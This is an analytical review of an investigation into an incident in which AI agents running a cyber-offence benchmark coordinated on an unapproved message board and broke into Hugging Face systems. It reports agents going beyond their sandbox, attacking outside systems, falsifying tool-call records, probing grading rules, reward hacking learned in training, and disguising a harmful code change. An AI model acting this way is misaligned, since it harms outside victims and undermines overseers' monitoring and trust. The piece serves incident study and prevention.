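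The messages came from a copy of the main place where the agents had communicated. About 1.2 million entries there carried the prefix that agents used for messages. Most were fragments of files that an agent had split up to send, which together made up nearly 6,000 files. The rest were single messages. Wijk and colleagues give about 63,000 single messages in their text, but the categories in one of their tables add up to about 70,000. The total of "more than 70,000 messages and files" is therefore safe, but approximate.

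Getting a representative set of transcripts took longer. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen were about the attack, but the team found the writers of only three of those in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

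For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board between 7 and 13 July. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely agent. (The table lists seven in the second group, which would make 101 messages, so it probably counts one twice.) Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is a little too confident for a sample of this size, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure slightly below 95%. But the test was worth doing, because without it the team would have drawn its conclusions from less than a third of the activity.

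The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team could not directly tell which agent had acted first. It estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test this method, the team hid known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The tested times came disproportionately from stretches with many known times, so the order of events is less certain elsewhere.

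Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through every transcript 12 times. Each time, it looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents based on the same model then read the top-rated passages and a random selection, and wrote up what they found. The humans then checked excerpts. Some findings rest on much less evidence. For example, the team examined only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that the attack was outside their task.

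### An OpenAI model as the analyst

GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team used as an analyst, had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimated that it powered about 5% of the agents involved and that an unreleased research model powered the rest. They therefore could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied or left things out of its analysis. They noticed no lies, but doubted that they would have caught them.

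Ordinary mistakes did more visible damage. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when one of the attacking agents submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, the first analyst did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have made it sound too serious, because the other agents had approved the change.

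The analysts produced more than a thousand pages, so the humans could check only a small part. The report's counts are probably more reliable than its descriptions of motives, because ordinary software can recount messages, while a motive depends on the analyst's interpretation. Models often miss the faulty step even in much shorter traces, so a motive found by one model in one pass is best treated as a lead.

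Using a model from another developer would have reduced the worry about loyalty, though not the ordinary errors. An open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face chose, can run on the premises, so the team would not have had to send confidential records to a competitor. The team could have had both models label the same few hundred passages and then read those the models labeled differently.

### Transcripts that were wrong in places

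At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool call records that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some known cases, and a well-made falsification would be harder to spot. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended too early.

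The false entries do not overturn the main findings. Messages stored elsewhere confirm much of what the transcripts contain, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent falsified its record on a large scale. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries, which the team found in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if the monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was counting only attempts to deceive a grader. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask OpenAI about the discrepancy.

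The answer matters for prevention because OpenAI's plan relies heavily on models that monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and those monitors need a record that the agents cannot change.

### Causes with good support

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. This resembles the joint causes described in the previous section, but nobody has published a test that removes only one of these conditions.

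The evidence on impossible tasks is the best of the three. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate of impossible tasks from the benchmark's developers, who think that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. This is compatible with the 22% figure because models may have solved some of these tasks in unintended ways.

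As evidence for the role of persistence, OpenAI reports that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to take part in the message board. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that runs longer also has more time to find the board by accident. As for the messages, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

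No single agent seems to have been decisive. One agent founded the main message board, but others had started a different one about five hours earlier without that agent knowing. Another agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, but was not a main coordinator of the break-in. Removing either agent might have delayed events without preventing them. Failure attribution would therefore give a misleading answer here even if the reader made no errors.

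The accounts also differ on the agents' goals. Fortune (2026) describes Hugging Face's reconstruction as proof that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI says much the same. Wijk and colleagues had their analyst examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the evaluation graded them, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most agents showed signs of both goals, and the team had no time to check the labels in detail.

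Investigators who had only Hugging Face's log could hardly have seen this difference, because an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for the grading rules may open the same files. The difference affects the repair, though, because moving the answers out of reach would do little to stop agents from looking for the grading rules.

Why the attack slowed is also unclear. Many agents, including all 11 that the analyst had identified as the most important coordinators, stopped early on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but do not know which one. Until the cause is known, OpenAI cannot count the stoppage as a safeguard that worked.

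### The role of training

Only OpenAI investigated how the agents acquired these habits. It searched the written reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they had no reason to use. The overall frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

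OpenAI also has a plausible explanation. In training, some agents completed tasks by forbidden means and were rewarded for completing them, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they extended this habit to unapproved channels. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment (of what the models were trying to do) as much as of security.

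This makes it likely that training contributed to the behaviour, but does not show how much. A rising curve shows that the behaviour increased during training, but it can't identify which examples caused the increase. To establish that, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the suspect examples and test whether it behaves better, and it reports no such experiment.

Wijk and colleagues could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training because their terms excluded that question. OpenAI also removed some details about the main model's training from the investigators' report. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but they could not follow this up. They also could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed access to it, including for its own researchers.

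OpenAI did test one remedy, which was to run the models with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. (OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.) In a new evaluation, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level under these conditions. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI does not say whether it tested the model behind most of the attack. The result supports the remedy but is weak evidence about what caused the behaviour, because good instructions can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause.

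### Questions that CAST would add

A CAST analysis would examine every controller, including the people who ran the evaluation, to explain why each one's actions made sense at the time. The published findings provide some of these explanations.

| Question | Published answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which constraint failed? | Agents in the evaluation had to stay cut off from outside systems | Answered |
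| What false beliefs did the agents hold? | They thought a grader would read their transcripts to check their method, but OpenAI used no such grader | Answered |
| Why did no agent alert a human? | Three to six considered it, and some saw no way to do it | Partly answered |
| Who was monitoring the agents' reasoning? | OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal coding work, not research runs | Answered |
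| Why did the evaluation contain impossible tasks? | The benchmark's developers had not intended them | Partly answered: it is unclear what OpenAI knew beforehand |
| Why did the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June? | On-call staff advised that it did not have to stop | **No answer:** their reasons are missing |
| Why did word of the message board not reach the responsible leaders? | Its existence and significance "were not apparent" to them | **No answer** |
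| What did the people who approved the restart on 7 July know? | Staff had repaired the weaknesses found so far | **No answer** |
| Did deadlines or competition affect these decisions? | None | **No answer** |

The unanswered questions all concern people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own chronology supports this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders linked unusual network activity to ExploitGym and to another such board. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

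If staff took the activity for a software weakness, fixing the weakness and restarting was sensible. In a CAST analysis, investigators would test this by interviewing the on-call staff and whoever approved the restart. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

The 27 June decision also weakens OpenAI's assurance that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but in June the responders did receive an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. A more promising change is a new rule requiring staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

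The analysis would also include Hugging Face's side of the control structure. The company says that serious warnings now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, so slow alerts may have contributed, but its disclosure does not include how long the first warning took to reach a responder.

### Independent investigators and their access

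The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises rules for such investigations that METR proposed before its staff completed this one. Companies would record all incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. They would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first so that the public learns the basic facts sooner.

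The inquiry at OpenAI was closer to the narrow kind.

| What METR wants for investigators | What this team had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

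Critics of the terms object that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. Agents had misused OpenAI's systems since May and gained extensive control over some of them on 19 July, but the inquiry covered neither period. It also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the behaviour formed part of a wider pattern, although METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions at several companies. OpenAI added one question to those METR had proposed, asking whether the benchmark had contributed. That is a fair question, but an inquiry allowed to examine the benchmark but not the training is more likely to find causes in the benchmark.

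OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the team published, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the team's private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from removals they mention in the text.

According to the reports, OpenAI told the team that it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal service that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. These limits are sensible for studying the break-in but poor for studying its causes. OpenAI became more generous as the work went on, extending two days to six. It had at first declined to assemble a broader set of transcripts because of the time required, but it supplied a nearly complete set after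 the sampling test exposed the gap. Wijk and colleagues praise its openness and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

The investigators also say that, while editing, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs the company's permission will face the same pressure. A legal right to the records, like the one air accident investigators have in many countries, would remove much of it.
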